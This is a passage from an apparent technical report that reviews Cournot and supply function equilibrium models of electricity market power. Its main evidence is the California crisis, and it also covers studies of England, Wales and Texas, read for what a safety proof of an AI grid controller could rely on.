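Fixed-price sales are the hardest input to obtain. Bushnell and colleagues could include them because regulators had taken part in the large deals and made them public, but they still had to estimate each PJM utility's hourly commitment from its share of peak demand. One per cent of PJM's peak demand is over 500 MW, and an error of that size in a firm's net position changes the simulated price a great deal when β is 861 MW. For a firm with costs of $30, the Cournot price is $99 at a net position of 600 MW and $425 at 800 MW. An operator can meter every power station, but it can't see private financial contracts unless the law requires firms to report them.

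Contracts also change when the market does. If a new controller made prices less volatile, retailers might buy less cover, and the net positions in the proof would be out of date. Theory is not much help in predicting contracts, because regulators had set the level of commitment in 1999. Bushnell calculated that California's firms should have sold 55 per cent of their output forward, but they sold none. His prediction for PJM was close, at 81 per cent against an actual 85. Most of the big firms would also not have chosen their 1999 commitments. According to Bushnell and colleagues, adding commitments equal to 1 per cent of capacity would have raised each large California generating company's profit by 4 to 6 per cent, and would have reduced the profit of each of the six largest firms in PJM.

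The import response is no more stable, because it depends on conditions in neighbouring regions. With a straight-line model, Bushnell estimated that each extra dollar in the price brought 125 MW into California in the summer of 1999 but only 28 MW in the summer of 2000, when the crisis had begun. In the five-firm example, reducing the response in that proportion raises the price from $58 to $173. The estimate also depends on the form of the curve. At average prices, New England's import response is three and a half times as strong with a logarithmic curve as with a straight line. The conclusions about 1999 held with either curve, but a prediction for an hour with unusually high prices might not.

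Bushnell and colleagues model outages as averages, so a 500 MW unit that breaks down 10 per cent of the time becomes a 450 MW unit that never breaks down. They note that this makes little difference to average prices in a competitive market, and it saves a lot of computing. But the model then has no hours in which two large units fail together. The study also leaves out planned maintenance, partly because the data did not exist for PJM and California and partly because a firm can time its maintenance to raise prices.

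### Several equilibria, or none

A price cap is enough to produce many Cournot equilibria. With a cap of $50 in the five-firm market, total output is 15,000 MW, and any division of it that gives each firm at least 2,000 MW is an equilibrium. No firm gains by cutting back, because the price can't go higher, and none gains by expanding, because that would lower the price on everything it sells. Each firm might produce 3,000 MW, or four might produce 2,000 MW each and the fifth 7,000 MW. As in the two-firm market, these equilibria have the same price but different flows. Bushnell and colleagues found many potential equilibria of this kind in PJM when they left out the commitments.

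A low-capacity line can leave the model with no equilibrium. Suppose firms A and B each serve their own town, have no running costs, and face local demand of 1,000 − 10P at price P. A 50 MW line joins the towns, and the operator sends power towards the higher price until prices are equal or the line is full. If A produces 475 MW, B earns most by producing 575 MW. A's best reply is then 675 MW, which fills the line in the other direction. B now earns more by cutting output to 475 MW and charging its own town a high price, since imports are limited to 50 MW. A's best reply is 575 MW, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed. At every pair of quantities, at least one firm would earn more by changing its output. With a 60 MW line there would be an equilibrium, in which each firm produces 667 MW at a price of $33 and no power flows between the towns.

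*Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator* (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to timing. When firms anticipate how the operator will respond to their output, the residual demand curve has kinks, and an equilibrium may not exist. If the firms and the operator move at the same time, so that each firm takes the flows as fixed, an equilibrium always exists under standard assumptions about costs and demand. It is also essentially unique if demand curves are straight lines and the operator maximises the value of power to consumers minus the cost of producing it. In the two towns, this version of the model gives 500 MW from each firm and a price of $50, whatever the size of the line. But it assumes that firms ignore the operator's reaction, which a power company with a trading desk is unlikely to do.

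The operator's objective also affects the equilibrium. Bose and colleagues studied a simplified California with a northern and a southern region joined by one line, in which all participants know the demand and generators have unlimited capacity. They compared operators that maximise the value of power to consumers minus either generating costs, generators' revenue or consumers' payments. In their example, power flows one way under the first objective, not at all under the second and the opposite way under the third. They also found a case in which the third objective leaves no equilibrium. An AI controller would be the operator in this game, so anyone who verifies it against the bids that firms made under the old dispatch rule may predict power flowing in the wrong direction.

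## Cournot models and the California crisis

The study of three American markets in 1999 explained prices after the event, while Borenstein and Bushnell (1998) made a forecast for California in *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power in California's Electricity*. They simulated the market from plant costs and past demand before it had any operating history. Their static Cournot model treats each hour separately, ignores how rivals might respond later, and models the small suppliers as a competitive fringe. They kept the ownership of power stations as it was before deregulation, when three regulated utilities were the major producers.

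The simulated firms had significant market power when demand was high. In the journal version, Borenstein and Bushnell (1999) found the greatest risk of market power in autumn and early winter, when hydroelectric output is lowest relative to demand. In some months the main transmission line between north and south reached capacity, which made the problem worse in the north. The amount of water available and the response of demand to price affected prices more than the planned sale of the largest utilities' plants did. Borenstein and Bushnell did not think this made deregulation a mistake, since firms in nearly all markets have some market power.

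### From opening to collapse

The market opened in April 1998. The utilities (Pacific Gas & Electric, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric) kept supplying households but sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies: AES-Williams, Reliant, Duke, Southern (also called Mirant) and Dynegy. According to Puller, in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, each of the five then owned 16 to 22 per cent of that type of plant, about 17,000 MW in all. The utilities now bought more power than they sold, so they had no reason to raise its price. The five companies therefore had the most to gain from high prices, and none of them appeared in Borenstein and Bushnell's simulation.

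Most power was sold through the Power Exchange, which ran a uniform-price auction the day before delivery. The Independent System Operator balanced the grid in real time and capped the price. Under the frozen retail rates, the utilities could charge customers no more than about $65 per MWh.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The market opens with a price cap of $250 per MWh |
| 1998–1999 | The utilities sell most of their gas-fired plants |
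| October 1999 | The cap rises to $750 |
| June 2000 | Wholesale prices jump |
| July 2000 | The cap falls to $500 |
| August 2000 | The cap falls to $250 |
| December 2000 | The utilities pay almost $400 for power they resell at $65 |
| January 2001 | Two utilities become insolvent, the Power Exchange closes and the state starts buying power |

Prices averaged $31 up to May 2000 and $141 in the summer and autumn that followed. The state's regulator rejected or deferred the utilities' requests to raise retail prices. After the utilities ran out of credit, supply fell short and some customers lost power. By June 2001, the state had spent about $8 billion on electricity. The dates of the collapse come from *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, which Ilias and Reynolds (2007) wrote for the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy.

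### How much of the rise was market power

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what each hour's price would have been if every firm had offered its power at cost. They started from metered demand and subtracted the actual output of nuclear, hydroelectric and other plants whose production they took as given. They used importers' bids to estimate how much less power would have come from outside the state at a lower price. For the remaining plants, they simulated random breakdowns 100 times for each hour and averaged the cost of the most expensive plant needed. If a simulation left too little capacity, they set the price at the cap, so genuine scarcity also raised their estimate of the competitive price.

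Wholesale payments rose from $2.04 billion in June to October 1999 to $8.98 billion in the same months of 2000. Of the increase, 21 per cent covered higher production costs, 20 per cent was extra profit that owners of cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market, and 59 per cent was due to market power. Market power accounted for about half of all payments in the summer of 2000. In *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, an earlier version of this work, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak found that market power had already raised the cost of power by about 16 per cent between June 1998 and September 1999, before the crisis.

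Borenstein and colleagues found that the relationship between the markup and the demand left for in-state fossil-fuel plants was much the same in all three years, which is the most useful result for a modeller. In 2000 that demand was high for far more hours. Total demand in late summer was only 6 per cent higher than a year before, but imports had fallen by almost half.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
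|---|---|---|---|
| Imports, late summer | 5,069 MW | 6,764 MW | 3,627 MW |
| Demand on in-state fossil-fuel plants, late summer | 6,639 MW | 5,690 MW | 10,007 MW |
| Estimated marginal cost per MWh, August | $28 | $31 | $76 |
| Actual price per MWh, August | $40 | $32 | $166 |

The price cap was $250 in late summer in all three years, so it does not explain the difference.

The monthly results support Borenstein and Bushnell's 1998 forecast that market power would appear when demand was high. They were right about the season only in 1999, when the excess over competitive payments was largest in October and November. In 1998 the excess was largest in August, and in 2000 it was largest in June, when it reached 63 per cent of payments.

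Some critics of the market-power explanation argued that prices elsewhere in the West were even higher, so a California seller was right to ask for more than its production cost. Borenstein and colleagues replied that California exported more than it imported in only 17 of the 22,681 hours they studied. Others pointed to the cost of starting plants, but this came to about $39 million over the whole period, less than 1 per cent of the excess payments. The gap between price and cost was close to zero in the quiet months from December to April in both winters, which suggests that the cost data had not missed anything large.

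These are good replies, but the treatment of breakdowns is weaker. Borenstein and colleagues used each plant's usual breakdown rate, because a firm can choose when to report a fault. Ilias and Reynolds cite testimony that outages in the summer of 2000 were well above their historical level. If firms reported false faults to withhold power, the estimate is right to count the effect on prices as market power. If the extra faults were real, the competitive price was higher than estimated. The auction data are not enough to tell which happened. Borenstein and colleagues also say that their figures include any price increases caused by errors and confusion in the market. Borenstein was on the Power Exchange's governing board, and his coauthors Bushnell and Wolak served on the system operator's surveillance committee.

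Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn reached similar conclusions in 2002 from public data. According to Ilias and Reynolds, the study found that prices from June to September 2000 were well above the cost of the most expensive plant needed, and that the five sellers produced less than they could have in hours when nearly any plant would have made money. Joskow and Kahn did not have hourly data on breakdowns or on how fast each plant could change its output.

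In 2003 Frank Wolak used actual bids to calculate the residual demand facing each seller. He found that each firm had much more power to raise the price by acting alone in the summer of 2000 than in the previous two summers, and concluded that the crisis could be explained without collusion. Ilias and Reynolds object that he did not check whether the firms' margins matched or exceeded what this power implied.

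### Puller's three benchmarks

Puller tested this directly by checking which theory of competition produces the observed prices. He used only the hour from 5 to 6 p.m., because by then plants have had time to reach the output their owners want. For each day from April 1998 to November 2000, he estimated how much the fringe would supply at each price and subtracted it from total demand. He then calculated the prices that would result, up to the price cap, if the five sellers offered at cost, played Cournot, or acted as a single monopolist.

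| Benchmark | Actual price minus benchmark, average |
|---|---|
| Competitive | $16.22 |
| Cournot | $3.28 |
| Joint monopoly | −$52.03 |

Only the Cournot difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best single result for the Cournot model in California, and it held in most of the subperiods Puller tried.

The exception was June to August 2000, when actual prices averaged $43 above the Cournot price. Those 92 days are less than a tenth of the sample, but they add about $4 to the average gap. That is more than the whole $3.28, so actual prices must have averaged slightly below Cournot in the rest of the sample. The model's errors were concentrated in the months when the grid was under most strain. Some customers had agreed to let the system operator cut them off in return for cheaper power. It did so five times in 1998, once in 1999 and 20 times in the first ten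 months of 2000.

The same pattern holds for the highest prices. Puller's Cournot price reached the cap on 13 days in 2000, while the actual price reached it in about 8 per cent of his observations for that year, or roughly 26 days.

Puller's test also takes as given which plants were running in each hour, which a safety proof would need to predict. He built the sellers' cost curves from those plants. If a firm had left a whole plant switched off to raise the price, that plant is missing from all three benchmarks, and the competitive price comes out too high. The test can therefore detect a firm that runs its plants below capacity, but it cannot determine how many more plants the firm should have started.

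### Conduct parameters and the Corts critique

Puller also estimated a conduct parameter, θ, for the sellers. It is the Cournot condition with a number added:

P − marginal cost = θ × q × |P′(Q)|

Suppose a firm produces 2,000 MW and one more megawatt lowers the price by a cent. A margin of $20 then gives θ = 1, the Cournot value. A firm that takes the price as given has θ = 0, and five equal firms acting together as a monopolist have θ = 5.

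Puller's estimate of conduct was 0.97 both for July 1998 to April 1999 and for April 1999 to November 2000, but 1.54 for June to November 2000 alone. He concludes that the crisis owed more to higher costs and less responsive residual demand than to a change in conduct. From July 1998 to April 1999, a 1 per cent rise in price reduced demand for the large sellers' power by 2.4 per cent. In the second half of 2000, the same rise reduced it by only 0.7 per cent, so the same conduct led to much larger margins.

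The estimates have known biases, most of which push θ down. The formula counts all of a firm's output as exposed to the spot price. If a firm produces 3,000 MW and has already sold half of it at a fixed price, a measured θ of 1 corresponds to a real θ of 2. Puller reports a widespread belief that Duke had such contracts in 2000, but he had no data on them. The risk that the utilities would not pay raised the sellers' true costs late in the year, which pushes the estimates up. Dynegy's figure of 2.39 is probably too high, because Puller lacked output data for many of its small plants. The California Public Utilities Commission, the regulator that refused the utilities' retail price increases, helped fund his work.

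A more basic objection, which the economist Kenneth Corts raised in 1999, is that estimates of θ can be badly wrong if firms are colluding. Economists often cannot observe costs, so they infer θ from how the price changes when demand does. Suppose colluding firms keep a margin of $40 both in a normal hour, when each produces 2,000 MW, and in a busy hour, when each produces 3,000 MW. They do not raise it in the busy hour because a firm then has the most to gain by undercutting the others. In the example above, the true θ is 2 in the normal hour and 1.33 in the busy one. But the economist sees the price stay the same while output rises, sets θ at zero and counts the $40 as part of the firms' costs.

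Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, tested how much this matters in practice. They estimated conduct in California from market prices and quantities alone, then compared the estimates with margins calculated from cost data. On their conduct scale, joint monopoly is 1 and five-firm Cournot is 0.2. The cost-based margins implied conduct of about 0.07 with each of the three fringe supply curves they used, while the estimates made without cost data were 0.06, 0.16 and 0.23, depending on the curve. The estimates made without cost data also showed market power rising sharply in 2000 and peaking at weekends, whereas the cost-based margins, adjusted for residual demand, hardly changed between years and peaked on weekday afternoons.

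This result does not apply directly to Puller, who had data on each firm's costs. He also reports that a more general model that allows for imperfect collusion gave very similar estimates. But the result matters for anyone hoping to repeat the exercise without such data. Good cost data existed in California because the plants had recently belonged to regulated utilities, and Kim and Knittel expected such data to become scarcer as independent companies took over.

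A second dispute concerns the slope of residual demand. Puller inferred it from his estimate of the fringe's supply, a method that is correct only if importers and other small sellers do not bid strategically. Orea and Steinbuks (2012), in *Estimating Market Power in Homogenous Product Markets Using a Composed Error Model*, measured the slope from actual bids in the Power Exchange. Their overall estimates of θ, 0.74 before April 1999 and 1.05 afterwards, were not statistically different from Puller's 0.97.

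But the firms did not all behave alike. In the later period, average θ ranged from 0.47 for Duke to 1.38 for Southern, and Orea and Steinbuks reject the assumption that all firms had the same value. Puller had also found differences between firms, but smaller ones. With slopes like Puller's, every firm's conduct rose above Cournot in the summer of 2000, but with the slopes from real bids, only Southern's did, and Southern's had been just as high the summer before. So it is still uncertain whether the Cournot model failed in the worst summer, and the answer depends on the slopes, which an operator would have to estimate in advance.

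Ilias and Reynolds found a different pattern. They studied the hours from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. between June and October 2000, excluding those when the line between zones was full, and sorted them into ten groups by demand. θ was about 1 when demand was lowest and slightly below 1 when it was highest. In the middle groups it was between 2 and 3, about what two equal firms would achieve in a Cournot market. Average withholding also peaked in the middle groups, at about 1,000 MW. They argue that coordination is profitable in these hours because the fringe is too weak to undo it but no firm can raise the price alone. At peak demand, they say, each firm can raise the price without the others. They see no conflict with Puller, since 5 to 6 p.m. is usually close to the daily peak.

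Their data were unusually good because the refund proceedings had made hourly information on individual plants available. They also filed testimony on withholding for one side of the case, the California Parties (the utilities and the state), whose request had led federal regulators to open the investigation. They chose cautious inputs, treating every reported outage as genuine and using the higher of the available cost figures.

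Coordination at middling demand is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the fifth group, a 1 per cent rise in price reduced the demand on the sellers by 3.2 per cent. For a firm with a fifth of the output, an error of ten percentage points in its margin then changes θ by about 1.6. Ilias and Reynolds also set θ to zero whenever the margin was negative, which removes errors that would make θ negative but keeps those that raise it. In the group with the lowest demand, the average margin was −42 per cent, yet the average θ was 0.8. When demand was highest, the price often hit the cap, which makes Cournot behaviour and collusion look the same.

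The table puts the four studies on one scale, where 1 is Cournot and 5 is joint monopoly for five equal firms.

| Study | Hours | Source of the residual demand slope | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Knittel, direct measure | All hours, 1998–2000 | Estimated fringe supply | 0.35 |
| Orea and Steinbuks | 5–6 p.m., April 1999 to November 2000 | Power Exchange bids | 1.05 |
| Puller | 5–6 p.m., June to November 2000 | Estimated fringe supply | 1.54 |
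| Ilias and Reynolds | 10 a.m.–10 p.m., June to October 2000 | Real-time market bids | 0.7 to 3.0 |

Part of the spread reflects real differences between hours. Kim and Knittel's average includes many night hours, and in the 45 per cent of all hours when the price was below the estimated cost, they counted the margin as zero. But even on weekday afternoons their measure is only about 0.46.

### What the simulations took as given

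Given actual demand, fuel prices, imports and price caps, the Cournot model came close to the average late-afternoon price over more than two years. It included none of the events that turned high prices into a crisis.

Fuel and pollution costs were one of them. Power stations in the Los Angeles area needed permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted, and permit prices were low until they rose sharply in the summer of 2000. Gas became more expensive too. The least efficient plants burn the most gas and emit the most, so their costs rose fastest and the supply curve became steeper. Even with every firm offering at cost, payments from June to October would have risen from $1.66 billion in 1999 to $4.53 billion in 2000. A Cournot simulation based on 1999 costs would therefore have started from costs that were much too low, whatever it assumed about strategy.

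The models also assume that buyers pay. At an average wholesale price of $141 per megawatt-hour, a utility lost $76 on each megawatt-hour it resold at $65. As these losses mounted, sellers had to consider whether they would be paid, which made selling less attractive. A model that treats each hour separately cannot represent how high prices reduced supply by weakening the buyers' finances.

The models also did not allow for ways around the rules. Generators sold power to another company at the state border, and that company sold it back to California above the cap. Traders called this megawatt laundering. An operator watching only the offers inside the state would have seen capacity disappear from the auction and return as expensive imports. The rules changed too, with three different caps in the summer of 2000. Puller suggests that prices returned to Cournot levels after August partly because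 sellers feared that the government would step in.

These studies also end too early to test the model on the events that matter most for a safety proof. Borenstein and colleagues' study ends in October 2000 and Puller's in November, but the utilities became insolvent in January 2001 and the power cuts followed.

### What a modeller could have bounded in 1999

At the end of 1999, price would have been the easiest quantity to bound for someone trying to prove that California would not run short. Puller points out that under any pricing strategy, the five sellers could only achieve prices between the competitive price and the joint monopoly price. The actual average price was within this band, but the band was about $68 wide on average, and the price cap set its upper limit on 112 days in 2000. The lower limit was less reliable, because the average price was below Borenstein and colleagues'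 competitive estimate in 10 of the 29 months they studied. They think the main reason was that the system operator paid some plants separately to run for local reliability, whatever the auction price, so more power was on the grid than their model allowed for.

Supply was much harder to bound. Late-summer imports averaged 5,069 MW in 1998 and 6,764 MW in 1999. In 2000 they averaged 3,627 MW, and average demand on the state's fossil-fuel plants was 51 per cent above the higher of its 1998 and 1999 values. A modeller who relied on the market's own record would have had only two earlier summers to go on, a poor guide to a system that depends on snowfall in the north-west and hot weather in neighbouring states. Longer records of rivers and temperatures would have helped, and Borenstein and Bushnell had already shown that water was one of the inputs that mattered most. The market's record contained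 nothing comparable for permit prices.

The modeller would then have had to allow for withholding. The five sellers owned about 17,000 MW, more than half of the state's average consumption in August 2000. No controller could have passed if the proof had to cover all of that staying off. A Cournot model would narrow the range, because it explains why firms keep selling most of their output. Ilias and Reynolds put average withholding in peak hours at 636 MW, or 1,277 MW if plants that their owners had shut down for lack of profit also count as withheld. Even on the lower count, it exceeded 1,000 MW in about a fifth of hours. These amounts are small next to 17,000 MW, but even with confidential records and after years of litigation, the estimate varies by a factor of two depending on how one classifies idle plants.

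A more realistic guarantee might have been that reserves were adequate as long as imports stayed above a certain level, gas and permit prices stayed below certain levels, and the utilities could pay their bills. These conditions were all observable to some degree, and a monitor would probably have raised the alarm by June 2000, about seven months before the utilities became insolvent. That would have left time to sign long-term contracts or raise retail prices, but not to build power stations, because environmental approval in California could take more than five years.

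## Supply function equilibrium models and their tests

A Cournot firm chooses one quantity for one hour. A real generator makes its offer before it knows demand, and in some markets the same offer applies for many hours. In England and Wales before 2001, a generator's offer prices applied for the whole day, including both the middle of the night and the evening peak. *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Klemperer and Meyer, 1989) lets each firm choose a whole curve, S(p), which gives the quantity it will supply at each price p. When demand is uncertain, a firm does better with a curve than with a fixed quantity or a fixed price. A supply function equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these curves.

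### The condition for equal firms

Suppose n equal firms have a constant marginal cost c and face a residual demand of D(p) + ε, where ε is a random shift. If the other n − 1 firms all offer S(p), the last firm's profit at price p is

(p − c) × [D(p) + ε − (n − 1)S(p)]

Raising the price by a dollar earns it a dollar more on everything it sells, which is S(p) when all firms behave alike. It also loses the margin p − c on sales that go to rivals or disappear. The best price balances the two effects, which gives

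(n − 1)S′ = S/(p − c) + D′

where S′ and D′ are the slopes of the two curves and D′ is negative or zero. The shift ε has dropped out. A curve that satisfies this condition is the best reply at every level of demand, so neither the firm nor the modeller needs to know how likely each level is. A safety proof could use that property, because it removes one set of probabilities that somebody would otherwise have to estimate.

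The condition gives the slope of the curve at each point but no starting point, so it has a whole family of solutions. In the earlier example, five firms with costs of $30 faced a residual demand of 20,000 − 100P. Let the first number vary from hour to hour, with 20,000 as its maximum. The solutions are

S = K × (p − 30)^¼ − (100/3) × (p − 30)

with a different curve for each value of the constant K. An offer curve may not bend backwards, and this rules out any price above the Cournot price at peak demand. At the other extreme, all the firms offer everything at cost.

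| Behaviour | Price at demand level 15,000 | Price at demand level 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers at cost | $30 | $30 |
| One of the curves in between | $32 | $40 |
| Highest supply function equilibrium | $35 | $58 |
| Cournot, solved separately for each level | $50 | $58 |

The highest equilibrium supply curve matches the Cournot price only at peak demand. At lower demand, rivals would sell more power if the price rose slightly, so a firm that raises its price loses more sales than a Cournot firm would.

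All the curves in between are equilibria too. If a firm's rivals offer a lot more power for a small rise in price, it has to do the same or lose sales, but it can hold back if they do. The choice of curve also changes the power flows. At peak demand, the highest curve shifts 2,833 MW to importers and small plants, the same amount as the Cournot outcome.

### How a price cap can select one curve

Holmberg (2008), in *Unique Supply Function Equilibrium with Capacity Constraints*, found conditions under which there is only one symmetric equilibrium. The firms must be identical, demand must not respond to price, the market must have a price cap, and there must be some chance that demand uses up all the capacity.

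With D′ = 0, the condition becomes (n − 1)S′ = S/(p − c), and its solutions have a markup proportional to S to the power n − 1. The curve must then reach full capacity exactly at the cap. If it got there at a lower price, a firm could raise the price of its last few megawatts and still sell them in a shortage. If the firms still had unsold power at the cap, any one of them could shave a cent off its price and sell much more. The markup is therefore

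p − c = (cap − c) × uⁿ⁻¹

where u is the share of capacity in use. For five firms with costs of $30, this gives the following prices. In the third column, each firm has already sold half its capacity at a fixed price, so its net position replaces S in the condition.

| Capacity in use | Cap of $250 | Cap of $250, half sold forward | Cap of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $44 | $30 | $91 |
| 80% | $120 | $59 | $427 |
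| 95% | $209 | $174 | $820 |

Contracts halve the price at 80 per cent but reduce it by only a sixth at 95 per cent, so a modeller who doesn't know the contracts makes the largest proportional errors in moderately busy hours. The cap affects prices even in hours when no offer comes near it, and a regulator can test this prediction by changing the cap.

The selection depends on the possibility of a shortage. In theory any chance above zero is enough, but a real firm may disregard an event it never expects to see. Holmberg and Newbery (2010), in *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions*, estimate very roughly that in Britain in 1990–95 the chance of a shortage was about 0.1 per cent in each half-hour at a reserve margin of 10 per cent, and that it fell by a factor of 100 for every further 10 percentage points of reserve. At a 30 per cent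 margin, that implies one half-hour of shortage in about 570 years.

Suppose the five firms disregard any demand above 80 per cent of capacity. Any four of them can meet the remaining demand, so no firm is indispensable, and every price from $30 to the $250 cap is an equilibrium when demand is 80 per cent of capacity. When demand is 50 per cent of capacity, the range is $30 to $64. Holmberg and Newbery make the general point that many equilibria return when producers neglect very unlikely outcomes.

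### Linear curves and unequal firms

Most applied work avoids the differential equation by assuming that every curve is a straight line. If marginal cost rises by m dollars per megawatt and residual demand falls by b megawatts per dollar, each of n equal firms offers β megawatts per dollar, where

β = (1 − mβ) × [(n − 1)β + b]

With five firms, m = 0.01 and b = 100, β is about 81, compared with 100 for a firm offering at cost. Baldick, Grant and Kahn showed that, under certain conditions, firms that repeatedly make their best reply to one another converge on this solution from any starting point. If a firm's rivals offer straight lines, its best reply is also a straight line. But curved equilibria still exist, so the model has one solution only because it excludes them by assumption. *Resolving the friction between Turnbull’s (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer’s (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces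 a conflict between two published versions of the straight-line solution to a mathematical error in the older one.

Linear models also ignore capacity limits. Sioshansi and Oren applied one to the Texas market in *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models*, and it often gave markups of less than $1 because it assumed that each of the many small generators could expand without limit. A straight line also can't represent the common practice of offering most of a firm's power near cost and the last few megawatts at a very high price.

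When firms differ in size, the small ones reach capacity at lower prices, so the large ones face fewer rivals as demand rises. Holmberg (2007), in *Supply Function Equilibrium with Asymmetric Capacities and Constant Marginal Costs*, solved a case of this kind and found a single equilibrium. Holmberg and Newbery use this model to compare Norway's 153 hydroelectric producers with eight equal firms with nearly the same score on a standard index of market concentration. The real producers are more competitive than the eight equal firms when demand is low and less competitive when it is high, so a model that replaced them with eight equal firms would underestimate prices in the tightest hours.

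Supply function equilibria are harder to find for general cost curves. In *Numerical Calculation of an Asymmetric Supply Function Equilibrium with Capacity Constraints*, Holmberg (2009) says that finding solutions in which no firm's supply curve bends backwards has been very difficult in practice. His method guesses the end of the curves, works back from there numerically and adjusts the guess until the solution is valid. A verifier could easily check that the resulting curves satisfy the equations, but that wouldn't rule out other solutions.

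### Transmission lines and stepped offers

On a network, a firm usually cannot choose one supply curve that is best for every level of demand. Holmberg and Newbery describe work by Robert Wilson in which demand varies separately at each location, so a firm's best curve depends on the probabilities of the different combinations of demand. In *Electricity generation with looped transmission networks*, Hu, Ralph and colleagues (2004) studied firms that each choose one number in a linear offer, and found that the equilibrium is sensitive to which bids the firms may choose.

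*Supply Function Equilibrium in Networked Electricity Markets* (Xiao, Bandi and Wei, 2023) obtains a unique output for every power station on a network with line limits. Each supplier offers D − w/p, where D is total demand, p is the price and w is the only number the supplier chooses. The paper also bounds how much strategic bidding can add to production costs. With five suppliers, none able to produce more than 30 per cent of demand, the increase is at most 10 per cent. A verifier could use this bound, but it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that offers follow the formula, whereas real offers come in steps. The second is that the market can meet demand without any one supplier, which excludes many of the hours when reserves are at risk.

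With stepped offers, there may be no equilibrium unless firms randomise their offers. Von der Fehr and Harbord showed in 1993 that this can happen when offers come in large blocks, prices can differ by tiny amounts and at least one firm is needed to meet peak demand. Baldick and Hogan replied that a curve with enough steps behaves much like a smooth one. Texas allowed 40 steps per offer, but according to Sioshansi and Oren, firms generally used between five and ten.

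### Pay-as-bid auctions

Under pay-as-bid settlement, which Great Britain's balancing market uses, a firm's revenue depends on its whole supply curve up to the market price, so its ideal curve is a sudden step at that price. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games* (Vanelli, Como and Fagnani, 2025) shows that if firms know the demand and may submit any continuous rising curve, there is generally no pure-strategy equilibrium. Under standard assumptions, one always exists if no curve may rise by more than K megawatts per dollar. Each firm then offers nothing up to some starting price, and K more megawatts for each dollar above it.

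The result depends on K, which limits how steeply a firm's supply can rise with price. *Nash equilibria of the pay-as-bid auction with K-Lipschitz supply functions* (Vanelli, Como and Fagnani, 2023) gives an example in which four unequal firms face a demand of 100 − 10p. The price is 7.79 when K is 5, 7.57 when it is 10 and 7.28 when it is 1,000, compared with 7.27 if all four firms offered at cost. For quadratic costs, the 2025 paper proves that the outcome approaches perfect competition as K grows. This is encouraging for pay-as-bid, but it assumes that firms know demand exactly, whereas the California panel expected some of them to guess wrong.

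Uniform pricing can have multiple equilibria, so its comparison with pay-as-bid pricing depends on which equilibrium is used. Genc (2007) found that when suppliers have limited capacity, payments under pay-as-bid can be lower than in some uniform-price equilibria.

### England and Wales

Richard Green and David Newbery made the first major application of the model in 1992, to the new market in England and Wales. Two companies, National Power and PowerGen, owned most of the plants that set the price. Green and Newbery calculated the range of equilibria from the plants' costs in 1988–89 and found that the duopoly could hold prices far above cost. Newbery's later paper with Holmberg reports that they estimated the resulting economic loss at 8.5 to 9.8 per cent of the industry's short-run profits with two firms and 1.3 per cent with five equal firms.

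Catherine Wolfram measured the actual margins in a 1999 study, using both direct estimates of plants' costs and methods that do not rely on them. Prices were above marginal cost, but well below what most oligopoly models predict for two large firms facing demand that hardly responds to price. She considered regulatory pressure, the threat of new entrants and fixed-price contracts as explanations.

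The supply function model can accommodate two of these. When Green and Newbery allowed for new gas-fired plants, the two firms' shares fell to 26 per cent each and the loss to 4.9 per cent of profits. Holmberg and Newbery calculate that selling half of expected output forward cuts the loss by a factor of 4 to 10. But these adjustments weaken the test, because an analyst who does not know the contracts can usually find a level of contract cover that makes the model fit the prices.

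In the Cournot model, a firm's forward sale makes its rivals produce less if they can see it. In a supply function equilibrium, a firm's forward sales don't change its rivals' offers when marginal costs and residual demand are linear and there is spare capacity. If marginal costs are convex and residual demand is concave, the forward sales make the rivals' offers less competitive.

Later in the decade the model erred in the other direction, predicting prices that were too low. Andrew Sweeting assumed that the firms had sold at least 80 per cent of their output forward, and concluded that the two largest were either colluding tacitly or keeping prices high to get better terms for future contracts and for the plants they were selling. A model in which each firm maximises its profit one day at a time allows for neither explanation. Prices collapsed in 2000–01 once new owners with smaller market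 shares began bidding to sell more.

### Texas

Sioshansi and Oren studied offers in the Texas balancing market in 2002 and 2003. This market handled 3 to 5 per cent of the electricity sold, and generators offered to raise or lower their output from a schedule set the day before. They excluded every day on which a line between zones was full, which left 340 days, or 8,160 hourly offers per firm. They estimated costs from fuel use, fuel prices and pollution charges, and treated each firm's schedule as its contracted quantity.

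For every hour, they calculated the curve that would have earned each firm the most against its rivals' actual offers. They then divided the firm's actual markup by the markup on that curve. A ratio of 1 means the firm bid as the theory predicts, and 0 means it offered at cost. The table shows the average ratio at different points on the curves of the three largest firms. The percentages are shares of the total increase or reduction that the firm offered.

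| Firm | Share of capacity | 20% of increase | 60% of increase | Full increase | Full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXU | 22% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Reliant | 17% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 38.9 |
| Calpine | 8% | 3.64 | 0.95 | 21.8 | 37.9 |

Sioshansi and Oren describe the offers of TXU and Reliant as somewhat consistent with the theory, but this is generous to TXU, whose markups on extra output were between a tenth and a quarter of the profitable level. They suggest that TXU feared regulation, or that high prices would have hurt its retail business, which had 2.9 million customers on frozen tariffs. Calpine's figures are very imprecise, and most of its excess came from the first quarter of 2002, when the market was a few months old. For the large firms Sioshansi and Oren tested, the data reject a ratio of 1.

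Most of the smaller firms priced themselves out of the market, with markups up to a thousand times the profitable level. Brazos Electric made no offer to increase output in 97 per cent of periods. Texas required every seller to offer some reduction in output, and four small firms met this rule with a single offer at −$1,000, the lowest price allowed, in 9 to 25 per cent of periods. The operator would have had to pay them $1,000 for each megawatt-hour they did not produce.

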